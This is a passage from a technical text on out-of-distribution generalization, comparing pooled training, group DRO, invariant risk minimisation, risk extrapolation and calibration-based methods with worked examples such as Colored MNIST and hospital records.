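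A high loss alone doesn't show whether an environment is neglected or noisy, but further measurements often do. The easiest check is to compare the losses with error rates that mean the same thing in every environment. Spanish had a high loss but a low error rate, which suggested that its loss was on a different scale. Checking the number of test cases in each class would have explained the low score at the CT centre.

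The next step is to train a separate model only or mainly for the hard environment and test it on new data from there. If it does much better than the shared model, the shared model fits that environment poorly. At hospital A, a separate model would reduce the risk from 10.36 to 9, so using the shared model adds only 1.36. If the separate model does no better, the cause could still be a shortage of data. Training it on a quarter, half and all of the available examples helps to check for a shortage. If the error is still falling when all the examples are used, that suggests more data would help, while an error that has levelled off suggests noise, weak inputs or an unsuitable kind of model.

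Training a larger model can test the last of these explanations, as it did for the mathematics problems. A hospital could test the inputs by examining some of its patients again with better equipment and seeing whether the predictions improve.

Recording the same outcome twice gives a direct measurement of label noise. If the two errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared difference between the readings is $2\sigma^2$. This would be about 18 at hospital A and about 2 at hospital B. Half the average squared difference estimates $\sigma^2$. With 30 patients and normally distributed errors, that estimate would be 9 at A with a standard error of about 2.3, precise enough to tell the two hospitals apart.

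Comparing repeated readings doesn't reveal errors that both readings share. If every doctor at a hospital follows the same mistaken rule for a diagnosis, their labels will agree perfectly and the noise will appear to be zero. Finding such errors requires a doctor from elsewhere or a more reliable test. Such a check matters most when a model trained for that hospital alone does well on its labels, because the model may have learned the mistaken rule.

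## Does worst-case training remove misleading cues?

A model can have a low risk at every training hospital and still fail at the next one if it relies on a cue that happened to work at all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. A classifier can do well in both countries by labeling animals on green backgrounds as cows, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. The difference between the two percentages suggests that the link between cows and grass depends on where people took the pictures, unlike a cow's shape. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend looking for relations that stay the same across the training environments, because these are more likely to hold elsewhere.

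Some researchers argue that worst-case training doesn't remove misleading cues. It has the same solution as pooled training with suitable environment weights, so it only interpolates between the environments it has seen. For example, if 80% of the training photographs from one country and 90% of those from another show grass, worst-case training prepares the classifier for any share between 80% and 90%, but the share in a new country may be far outside that range.

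### A cause and an effect

Their main example has one input that causes the label and another that the label causes:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. We can think of $X_1$ as exposure to a toxin, $Y$ as the severity of a disease and $X_2$ as a symptom. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. A linear rule that predicts $aX_1+bX_2$ has the risk

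$$R(a,b)=\sigma^2(1-a-b)^2+\sigma^2(1-b)^2+b^2$$

The best coefficients within one environment are $a=1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $b=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. They put almost all the weight on the symptom, because it tracks the disease with an error variance of only 1, while predicting the disease from the toxin leaves an error variance of 10 or 20.

The risk grows with $\sigma^2$ for every rule except the one that uses only $X_2$, so the worst-case fit depends only on the noisier environment. The last column of the table gives the risk in a new environment where $\sigma^2=10$ and $X_2$ is always zero, perhaps because patients take a drug that suppresses the symptom.

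| Rule | Coefficient on $X_1$ | Coefficient on $X_2$ | Risk, variance 10 | Risk, variance 20 | Risk when $X_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18.79 |
| Worst-case | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 19.07 |
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Always predicting zero has a risk of 20 in the new environment, and the first two rules are barely better than that. Worst-case training does slightly worse than pooled training because it puts more weight on the symptom. If $X_2$ is stuck at 100 instead of zero, the worst-case rule's risk exceeds 9,000, while the causal rule's risk is still 10.

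Changing the baseline doesn't remove the weight on $X_2$. Subtracting the best achievable risk from each environment's risk gives a coefficient of 0.934 on $X_2$, and maximising the smallest explained variance gives 0.909. Any mixture of the two environments gives the same fit as a single environment with a variance between 10 and 20, so the coefficient is always between 0.909 and 0.952.

However, the causal rule has more than ten times the risk of the other rules in the training environments, so a hospital that expects the symptom to remain informative has a good reason to choose one of the others.

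### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the same problem into an image task called Colored MNIST, using the well-known MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They constructed it in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another.
2. Flip the label in a random 25% of cases.
3. Colour each image red or green, so that the colour agrees with the final label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

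Two simple rules then have these error rates:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Digit only | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The colour rule has the lower average training error and the lower worst training error (20% against 25%). Pooled and worst-case training therefore both select the colour rule, which fails on 90% of test cases.

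Colour has this advantage only because of the flipped labels. Without them, the digit rule would make no errors and would do best under either objective. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that when a stable rule can predict perfectly, pooled training makes sense, although pooled training may need data from many environments. They also warn that cues are often easier to learn than the real features, so a network trained on too few examples may still learn the cue.

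With real networks, pooled training reached an accuracy of 17.1% in the test environment. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, reached 22.3% on the same task with worst-case training, but this improvement was about as large as the variation between worst-case training runs. Guessing would give 50%, and a network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.0%, close to the limit of 75%.

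### When worst-case training does remove a cue

Based on the two error tables, worst-case training would choose the digit rule over the colour rule if the colour rule's error exceeded 25% in any training environment. An environment where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time would be enough, even though the cue isn't reversed there.

That environment can also be very small. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in most of the data and 10% of the time in the rest. Pooled training keeps the colour rule until the reversed environment supplies about 19% of the data. Worst-case training drops the rule at any share, provided the reversed environment has enough examples to estimate its risk.

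Sagawa and colleagues grouped bird photographs by bird type and background. A rule based only on the background is wrong for every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, so group DRO can't reach a low worst-group risk without learning to recognise the birds.

The same approach would work on Colored MNIST, where the colour doesn't match the label in about 15% of the training images. If we group the images by label and colour instead of by source, the colour rule is wrong for every image in two of the four groups. The digit rule has an error of 25% in each group, so worst-case training on the same images would now choose it. But we can only form these groups if we already know that colour is a cue. A developer who knows only which hospital each record came from can't group the records by cue, so worst-case training won't remove a cue that works in every hospital.

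Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, held out each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn. In this test, including the reversed environment in training mattered far more than the choice of objective. When it was included, group DRO reached 72.4% and 73.1% on the other two environments, and pooled training did almost as well, with 71.8% and 72.8%. When it was held out, group DRO scored 10.0% on it, the same as the colour rule would. If the two training environments are equally large, including the reversed one means that colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the combined data, so colour is of little use to pooled training either.

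Adding an environment where the cue is absent may not help. Salaudeen and Koyejo also built a test from pictures of urban subjects, such as houses and guitars, and non-urban ones, such as giraffes. In one environment the urban subjects are cartoons and the non-urban ones are paintings, in another the styles are swapped, and the third contains only photographs. They trained on the photographs and one of the mixed environments, then tested on the other. Group DRO's accuracy was 37.7% on one mixed environment and 42.1% on the other, compared with 31.2% and 42.8% for pooled training. All four figures are worse than guessing. The networks probably learned to recognise the subjects in photographs and to rely on style in everything else. The photographs include no cartoons or paintings, so training on them didn't discourage this.

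### When the causal rule is the worst-case solution

Worst-case training fails in the example of the toxin and the symptom because the maximum covers too few environments. For linear models, Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers a much larger set, which contains every environment that changes the inputs in any way without changing how the label is produced from its causes. Over this set, the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case risk. If a rule gives any weight to the symptom, some environment in the set shifts the symptom far enough to make the rule's risk arbitrarily large.

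Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that a single environment can be enough. Let $Y=f(X)+\xi$, where $f$ is the causal function and $\xi$ is noise that has the same distribution in every environment. In training, some inputs may depend on $\xi$, as the symptom does. Now suppose that in one environment all the inputs are independent of $\xi$. The risk of any rule $g$ there is

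$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$$

This is at least $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. The causal function's risk is exactly $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ in every environment, so no rule can have a lower maximum risk.

The proof requires the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to be the same in every environment. Suppose it is 20 in one environment and 10 in a second, where random numbers with the usual variance of 21 replace the symptom $X_2$. The worst-case rule then still gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.26. Using the symptom lowers the risk in the noisier environment, and the risk in the quieter one can rise somewhat before it becomes the maximum. Subtracting the causal rule's own risk from each environment's risk would fix this, but calculating that baseline requires knowing the causal rule.

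When changes are limited, the causal rule is too cautious. Let $\sigma^2=10$, and suppose new environments can add an independent shift to the symptom with a variance of up to $k$. The worst-case rule is then

$$b=\frac{10}{11+k},\qquad a=1-b$$

The coefficient on the symptom is 0.91 without any shift, 0.5 at $k=9$ and 0.1 at $k=89$, and approaches zero as $k$ grows. The rule for $k=9$ has a risk of at most 5 under the shifts it is designed for, half the causal rule's 10, but its risk is 25 if the variance of the shift is 89. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a worst-case rule does at least as well as the causal function over any set of changes within the one it is designed for, but can do worse if the real changes go beyond that set.

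Bühlmann describes anchor regression, a practical method for limited shifts. It splits the prediction error into a part that the environment labels can predict and a remainder, and multiplies the squared size of the first part by a number $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$ the method is ordinary regression. In a linear model, the resulting score equals the worst-case risk over shifts with up to $\gamma$ times the variance of those in the training data. Setting $\gamma$ above 1 therefore prepares the model for larger shifts than the training data contain, but only in the same directions.

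None of these theorems guarantees that we can find the causal function. Christiansen and colleagues show that two models can fit the training data equally well and still make different predictions when the inputs change. If new inputs fall outside the range of the training data, the analyst also has to assume how the function continues there, for example in a straight line.

### Invariant risk minimisation

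An older method, invariant causal prediction, looks for causes directly. It tests whether the label's relation to each subset of the inputs is the same in all environments, then keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If its assumptions hold and the tests use a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that all the selected inputs are causes. Bühlmann reports an application to 6,170 yeast genes, with data from normal yeast and from strains with one gene deleted. The method found only eight effects of one gene on another, but checks against held-out deletions confirmed six of them.

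This caution suits a biologist choosing the next experiment, but the method is of little use for photographs, where no single pixel causes the label. It also requires the noise in the label to have the same distribution in every environment, which is false in the toxin example. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to avoid both limitations.

IRM divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the inputs into features, and a final predictor $w$, which turns the features into an answer. The same $w$ must be the best possible one for those features in every training environment:

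$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

In the toxin example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the condition, because the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments. A representation that keeps only $X_2$ doesn't, because the best coefficient is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. The noise can differ between environments without causing a problem, because it changes the size of the risk but not the best coefficient on $X_1$.

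The constraint is hard to enforce in a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. The practical version, IRMv1, is

$$\min_f\;\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative measures whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in environment $e$. Among linear rules in the toxin example, only the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero have a derivative of zero in both environments. The causal rule has the lower risk, so IRMv1 selects it when $\lambda$ is large enough. Worst-case training on the same two environments produced a rule that relies on the symptom.

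The required $\lambda$ depends on how much the environments differ. The total training risk is 30 for the causal rule and 1.875 for the pooled rule, whose penalty is $0.687\lambda$, so the pooled rule scores better until $\lambda$ reaches about 41. If the two variances were 10 and 11 instead of 10 and 20, $\lambda$ would have to reach about 1,500.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a general version of this weakness. If a model's total training risk is at most $\delta$, its squared derivative in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the derivative changes with $w$. A model that fits the training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, even if it relies on a misleading cue. Large networks can often fit their training data this closely, so the penalty is least reliable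 for the models IRM was supposed to help. Yoshida and Slavakis propose a modified penalty that simulates more varied environments, and report that it outperformed earlier versions of IRM on simulated data and four image datasets.

The number of environments is another limit. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with $d$ inputs, a rule that is invariant across more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied training environments is invariant in all others, where $r$ is the number of independent features the representation keeps. With 100 inputs, that means about 200 environments if the representation keeps one feature and just over 50 if it keeps 50. Two were enough in some of their experiments, so the bound may be higher than necessary. But Salaudeen and Koyejo cite a 2020 result by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski that IRM can fail to remove misleading cues unless there are more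 environments than cues.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues start from group DRO but let the environment weights fall below zero. Their method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), allows weights down to a negative number $\lambda_{\min}$, as long as they still sum to one. With $m$ environments, the objective becomes

$$\min_f\;\Big[(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e(f)\Big]$$

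With two environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the higher risk gets a weight of 2 and the lower one a weight of −1. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule then scores $2\times20\%-10\%=30\%$, while the digit rule still scores 25%, so training selects the digit rule. The colour rule would have this 30% error in an environment with 70% agreement. The method therefore extrapolates the trend from 90% to 80% agreement to an environment where colour is less reliable than the digit.

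A simpler version, V-REx, adds a multiple of the variance of the risks to their sum. The digit rule has the same risk in both environments, so it incurs no penalty. Both versions can raise the training risk, even in the worst training environment, and Krueger and colleagues argue that good performance elsewhere sometimes requires this. They also prove that equal risks identify the causal coefficients in a linear model if every input has three environments in which it is fixed at different values, and the label noise is the same in all environments.

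In the toxin example, however, equalising the risks favours the symptom, $X_2$. The rule that uses $X_2$ as its prediction has a risk of exactly 1 in both environments, while the causal rule has risks of 10 and 20. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the coefficient on $X_2$ rises from 0.952 to 0.968, and it approaches 1 as $\lambda_{\min}$ falls further. In simulations based on this example, Krueger and colleagues found that risk extrapolation performed poorly when the label noise varied and that IRM did better. Risk extrapolation needs comparable losses even more than group DRO does, because it penalises any difference in risk, whether or not a misleading cue causes it.

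IRM, by contrast, can fail when the training environments also differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. Krueger and colleagues tested each of these differences on Colored MNIST, and V-REx did better than IRM in all three cases. When the differences were large, IRM never beat guessing in 340 randomly chosen settings, though V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of them.

### How much depends on tuning

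The first published results on Colored MNIST made both methods look like a solution. Later tests, which chose the settings differently, did not. The table gives the accuracy in the reversed environment when it was absent from training:

| Method | Settings of the original study | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on the reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17.1% | 10.0% | 26.5% |
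| Group DRO | 22.3% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| IRM | 66.9% | 10.0% | 51.0% |
| V-REx | 68.7% | 10.0% | 49.7% |

The first column comes from Krueger and colleagues, who note that they tuned on the test set to get some of their results. The other two come from Salaudeen and Koyejo. When they chose the settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, none of the four methods did better than the colour rule. Colour gives the right label for 85% of those images, while the digit gives it for at most 75%. A setting that made IRM ignore colour would therefore score lower than one that didn't, and would not be chosen.

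The high figures show that IRM and V-REx can find the stable rule, but are weak evidence that a developer would find it in practice, because a developer preparing a model for an unknown hospital has no data from that hospital to tune on. On broader image benchmarks, neither method has reliably beaten well-tuned pooled training.

Salaudeen and Koyejo's own method learns two sets of features, one stable and one specific to each environment, and tries to make them independent among examples with the same label. The researchers also choose the method's settings by how well it achieves this independence, instead of by accuracy. It reached 53.0% accuracy in the reversed environment without using any data from it, but only 54.7% and 60.1% in the other two, so it largely avoided colour without learning much about the digits.

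### Generating the missing environments

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) ask an expert to draw a causal diagram showing which mechanisms may change in a new environment. For Colored MNIST, the diagram allows any change in how the colour depends on the label, but nothing else. An algorithm then searches the environments that fit both the diagram and the training data for the one where the current classifier does worst. It adds examples from that environment to a collection, trains a new classifier on the whole collection with group DRO, and repeats the search.

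The process needed only a few rounds. The first classifier guessed at random, and the algorithm generated an environment where colour almost perfectly predicted the label. The next classifier learned to use colour, so the algorithm generated an environment with the colours reversed. Training with group DRO on both environments produced a classifier that ignored colour.

Jalaldoust and colleagues compared the result with three classifiers trained on the usual two environments, with 90% and 80% agreement. For each classifier, they calculated the largest error rate in any environment that the diagram allows:

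| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| IRM | 0.65 |
| Their method | 0.25 |

This is a harder test than the usual one with 10% agreement, because the diagram also allows colours that never agree with the label. Random guessing would have an error of 0.5, and even IRM did worse than that. Jalaldoust and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct, since only their method had access to the diagram. The results still show that group DRO relied on colour when trained on the original environments but not when trained on the generated ones. The difference came from the expert's knowledge that the link between colour and label could change.

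A diagram can also show that a non-causal input is safe to use. In another example from the same paper, the label depends on ten known causes and a hidden factor, which flips it in 20% of cases. One measurement reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in training but is useless in the target environment. Another is an effect of the label that copies it 90% of the time, by a mechanism that never changes. Three rules have these error rates:

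| Inputs used | First training environment | Second training environment | Target environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and unreliable measurement | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stable effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal rule is equally accurate everywhere, but its error in the target environment is five times that of the rule based on the stable effect. When Jalaldoust and colleagues ran their algorithm on this example, it selected the stable effect, with a worst-case error of about 5%. A blood test that responds to a disease the same way at every hospital could be a similarly useful predictor, even though the test result doesn't cause the disease.

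## What happens to predicted probabilities

A classifier that ignores misleading cues can still harm its users if they need a probability as well as an answer. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 20%. If a model predicts twice the true risk for every patient, they will treat too many people, even though the model ranks the patients perfectly. Worst-case training can distort probabilities like this because it fits them to a mixture of environments that may not resemble the population the model is used on.

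### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between prediction and outcome over buckets of similar predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\big|$$

Bucket $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ cases, with an average prediction of $\bar p_b$ and an observed frequency of $\bar y_b$. Suppose a model predicts a risk of about 20% for 60 patients and about 70% for another 40. If 15 patients in the first group (25%) and 24 in the second (60%) fall ill, the gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the calibration error is $0.6\times5+0.4\times10=7$ points.

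If every environment uses the same buckets, the pooled error cannot exceed the size-weighted average of the environments' errors. It can be much lower, as in the earlier example where opposite gaps at two hospitals cancelled. Measuring each environment separately prevents this cancellation, but the errors are then harder to estimate. A perfectly calibrated bucket of 20 patients with a 30% risk has an average gap of about 8 points by chance, so small hospitals tend to look worse calibrated than large ones.

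In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measure calibration without grouping predictions into buckets. They use logistic regression to fit a smooth curve relating outcomes to predictions, then average the distance between the predictions and the curve. This absolute calibration error suits rare outcomes, but it can miss miscalibration that the curve is too simple to fit.

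### One probability for two environments

The effect of the objective is easiest to see in a model with no inputs, which must give everybody the same probability $p$. Suppose an event happens to 10% of people in one environment and 50% in another. Under log loss (cross-entropy), the risks are

$$R_1(p)=-0.1\ln p-0.9\ln(1-p),\qquad R_2(p)=-0.5\ln p-0.5\ln(1-p)$$

The second risk is lowest at $p=0.5$, where both risks equal 0.693. Any other value of $p$ raises the second risk, so 0.5 is the worst-case solution. It overstates the probability in the first environment by 40 points. The table compares it with two alternatives. The pooled column assumes environments of equal size.

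| Objective | Probability | Calibration error, first | Calibration error, second | Calibration error, pooled | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Equal average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.780 | 0.116 |
| Minimax regret | 0.285 | 0.185 | 0.215 | 0.015 | 0.795 | 0.102 |

No single predicted probability can be right in both environments. Training on the average loss splits the error evenly between them, training on regret splits it almost evenly, and worst-case training puts all of it in the environment where the outcome is easier to predict.

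With inputs, the same thing can happen at each value of $x$. Let $\pi_e(x)$ be the true probability of the event in environment $e$, and $p_e(x)$ the density of the inputs there. If training settles on environment weights $q_e$, a sufficiently flexible model predicts

$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_e q_e\,p_e(x)\,\pi_e(x)}{\sum_e q_e\,p_e(x)}$$

This is the correct probability for a population mixed in the proportions $q_e$. Pooled training uses the same formula with each environment's share of the data as its weight, so its probabilities are correct for the pooled population. Worst-case training replaces those shares with weights that depend on how hard each environment is.

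If $\pi_e(x)$ is the same in every environment, the weights cancel, and a flexible model is calibrated in every environment with positive weight, but not necessarily in those with zero weight.

### Why the weight moves towards uncertainty

Under log loss, the irreducible error is the entropy of the label, which for a yes-or-no event is highest at a probability of 50%. The worst-case solution therefore tends towards uncertain predictions. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) consider a game in which a decision maker announces a distribution and an opponent then picks the true one from a known set. If the set is closed and convex, then under very general conditions the decision maker minimizes the worst-case log loss by announcing the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. They credit Flemming Topsøe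 with finding this connection more than 20 years earlier.

The mixtures of a few environments form such a set, and a short argument shows why the result holds for them. Let $P^*$ be the mixture with the highest entropy $H(P^*)$. No announcement can have an expected loss below $H(P^*)$ if $P^*$ is true, so no worst-case loss can be lower than that. Now move a small fraction of the way from $P^*$ towards any other mixture $P$. The entropy cannot rise, and its rate of change is

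$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\ln p^*(Y)]-H(P^*)\le 0$$

Announcing $P^*$ therefore costs at most $H(P^*)$ whichever mixture is true.

In the two-rate example, mixtures can have any event rate from 10% to 50%. Entropy is highest at 50%, so the maximin prediction is 50%. If the second environment's rate were 70% instead, the prediction would still be 50%, which is 40 points too high for the first environment and 20 points too low for the second.

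Grünwald and Dawid say they neither advocate nor criticise the worst-case rule, and they warn that it has its own problems. They also show that similar theorems hold when the loss is the excess over the best possible prediction. Under log loss, that excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising its largest value gives the regret solution. In the example, the regret solution puts 46% of the weight on the uncertain environment, while the worst-case solution puts all of it there.

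The analysis of cross-entropy by Guo and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for models with inputs. Their objective separates into a part that is common to all environments and a part that is linear in the environment weights $\gamma_e$. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each category $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_c(X)\,X]=\sum_e\gamma_e\,\mathbb{E}_e[\mathbf 1(Y=c)\,X]$$

Here $p_c(X)$ is the predicted probability of category $c$, and both sides of the equation average over the target population's inputs. If one of the inputs is a constant, the average predicted probability of a category equals the weighted average of its frequencies in the training environments. When one environment has nearly all the weight, the average prediction is close to the category's frequency in that environment, regardless of its frequency in the target population.

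These are mathematical results about ideal solutions. Measurements on trained models are much scarcer.

### Measurements on hospital records

Pfohl and colleagues provide the closest test, because they defined groups by age, sex or ethnicity and not by the outcome. They trained models for five tasks, the largest of which used records of 212,140 Stanford patients. For deaths in hospital, the pooled model had an absolute calibration error of 0.27 percentage points overall, 0.63 among patients aged 18 to 30 and 0.68 among those aged 75 to 90. The error for the youngest group is almost as large as that group's death rate, which was 0.69%.

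The death rate rises to 4.08% in the oldest group, so the log loss there is higher even for a perfect model. A model that uses only age group could achieve a loss of about 0.17 at best for the oldest patients and 0.04 for the youngest. Predicting a 15% risk of death for the youngest patients, about 20 times the true figure, would raise their loss only to about that of the oldest.

As expected, when Pfohl and colleagues applied group DRO to age groups, calibration error fell by 0.37 points in the oldest group and rose in the younger groups. Log loss also rose in the younger groups, and the models ranked those patients less accurately. Each patient's age was an input to the models, so they could have predicted a different risk for each group. Predictions for the younger groups probably got worse because those groups had too little weight for the models to fit them well.

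The different versions of group DRO gave similar results for groups based on sex or ethnicity. Across all five tasks, pooled training was usually at least as good as the alternatives, but some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration for predicting long hospital stays. Training separate models also reduced the error for predicted deaths by 0.30 points in patients aged 18 to 30 and by 0.27 in those aged 30 to 45.

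### Measurements on benchmark datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the widest set of measurements, from more than 10,000 models trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets. The table gives expected calibration error in percentage points for eight of the datasets, when the methods had access to any available group labels. Reweighting gives groups fixed weights based on their size, without minimising a maximum.

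| Dataset | Pooled training | Group reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes (deaths, from clinical notes) | 2.1 | 14.1 | 22.2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 21.1 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 0.3 | 37.2 | 29.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNetBG (altered backgrounds) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 10.4 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
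| Living17 (animals) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

Group DRO raised the error by 12 to 29 points on three medical datasets and slightly lowered it on three image datasets. Reweighting raised it by a similar amount on the medical data, so taking a maximum cannot be the main cause of the increase.

A better explanation is that the groups depend partly on the label. On the three datasets with large increases, one of the two labels is rare, and giving its groups more weight makes that label look more common than it is. If 10% of patients have a disease and training gives equal weight to the sick and the healthy, the predicted odds of disease rise ninefold for every patient. A patient with a true risk of 10% then gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 5% gets 32%.

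The model can still rank patients about as well after this change. The area under the curve (AUC) measures ranking as the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On MIMICNotes, the AUC was 85.3% with pooled training and 85.0% with group DRO, although calibration error rose tenfold. On CheXpert, the AUC rose from 84.8% to 86.0%. But on CXRMultisite it fell from 93.1% to 79.4%, so group DRO worsened the ranking there as well as inflating the probabilities.

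Inflated probabilities also affect decisions. On MIMICNotes, group DRO raised the average accuracy over the two classes from 59.9% to 76.5%, because the model recognised many more of the patients who died. But the share of its predicted deaths that were correct fell from 63% to 26%. Yang and colleagues found the same conflict between worst-group accuracy and precision on other datasets, and warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone in medicine.

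The calibration figures are pooled over each test set, so they do not show which groups had the wrong probabilities. Pooled error could even rise while calibration improves in a small group.

### The objective or the regularisation?

Group DRO on neural networks usually comes with strong regularisation or early stopping, and either can change the predicted probabilities on its own. A penalty on large parameters pulls predictions towards 50%. If it halves the log-odds, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%. That improves calibration in an overconfident network and worsens it in one already well calibrated.

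Yang and colleagues tuned each method separately, so their comparison mixes the effects of the objective and the settings. On the three most affected datasets, last-layer retraining on balanced data had a higher error than group DRO, about 40 points on each. On MIMICNotes, where roughly one patient in ten died, a model that gave everybody a risk close to 50% would also have an error of about 40 points. Balancing alone does not normally remove the differences between patients' predicted risks, so heavy shrinkage may have contributed.

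Pfohl and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. Their group DRO models used the learning rate, network size and dropout (a form of regularisation) that had worked best for pooled training, although the stopping rule and the sampling of groups could still vary. Choosing among models by worst-group AUC increased overall calibration error even without group DRO, so the selection rule also matters. A cleaner test would train models with both objectives at the same regularisation strengths, as Sagawa and colleagues did for accuracy, and measure calibration in every group.

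Even poorly calibrated probabilities can help a model decide when to abstain. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that when group DRO models answered only the cases they were most confident about, accuracy generally improved in every group, which was not consistently true of ordinary models. In MultiNLI, however, two groups became less accurate at the highest confidence levels. The researchers found that 17 of the 20 most confident cases from those groups had the wrong label. Such labels also inflate measured calibration error, because they make correct, confident predictions count as mistakes.

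### Calibration as a route to robustness

So far, poor calibration has been a possible side effect of worst-case training. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, by Wald and colleagues, instead makes good calibration in every training environment a goal, because it can remove misleading cues. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,\,E=e]=\alpha$$

for every environment $e$ and every probability $\alpha$ that the model gives there. If patients with the same predicted risk fall ill more often at one hospital than at another, the model has probably used a feature whose meaning differs between the hospitals.

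Requiring a model's confidence to be correct in every training environment can identify a stable rule that worst-case training misses. On Colored MNIST, a model trained for the worst case relies on colour rather than the digit. Colour agrees with the label more often in one training environment than in the other, so no single confidence level based on colour is correct in both. The digit is equally reliable in both environments, so a single confidence level based on the digit can be correct in both.

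Wald and colleagues prove that this works for a linear classifier with normally distributed features. If there are more than twice as many training environments as misleading features, and the environments are sufficiently varied, a classifier that is calibrated in all of them gives those features no weight. It is then also calibrated in new environments of the same type. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and the researchers present it mainly as motivation for their practical methods.

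Calibration also helps with tuning, which earlier decided whether methods such as IRM found the stable rule. Across models trained on Colored MNIST in three ways, average calibration error in the training environments correlated at −0.92 with accuracy in the reversed environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. A developer without any data from the new environment could therefore choose the model with the lowest average calibration error among those with acceptable accuracy.

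The training method, called CLOvE, adds a penalty for calibration error in each environment to the usual loss. Wald and colleagues compared it with two ways of recalibrating a finished model. Both use isotonic regression, which replaces the model's scores with probabilities without reversing their order. One version fits all the validation data together. The other minimises the largest squared error in any environment. The table gives accuracy for the worst unseen region in FMoW (satellite images), for an unseen hospital in Camelyon17 (tissue slides) and averaged over groups in CivilComments:

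| Dataset and original training | Original | Pooled recalibration | Worst-case recalibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, pooled training | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17, pooled training | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments, pooled training | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| CivilComments, group DRO | 71.7% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 80.1% |

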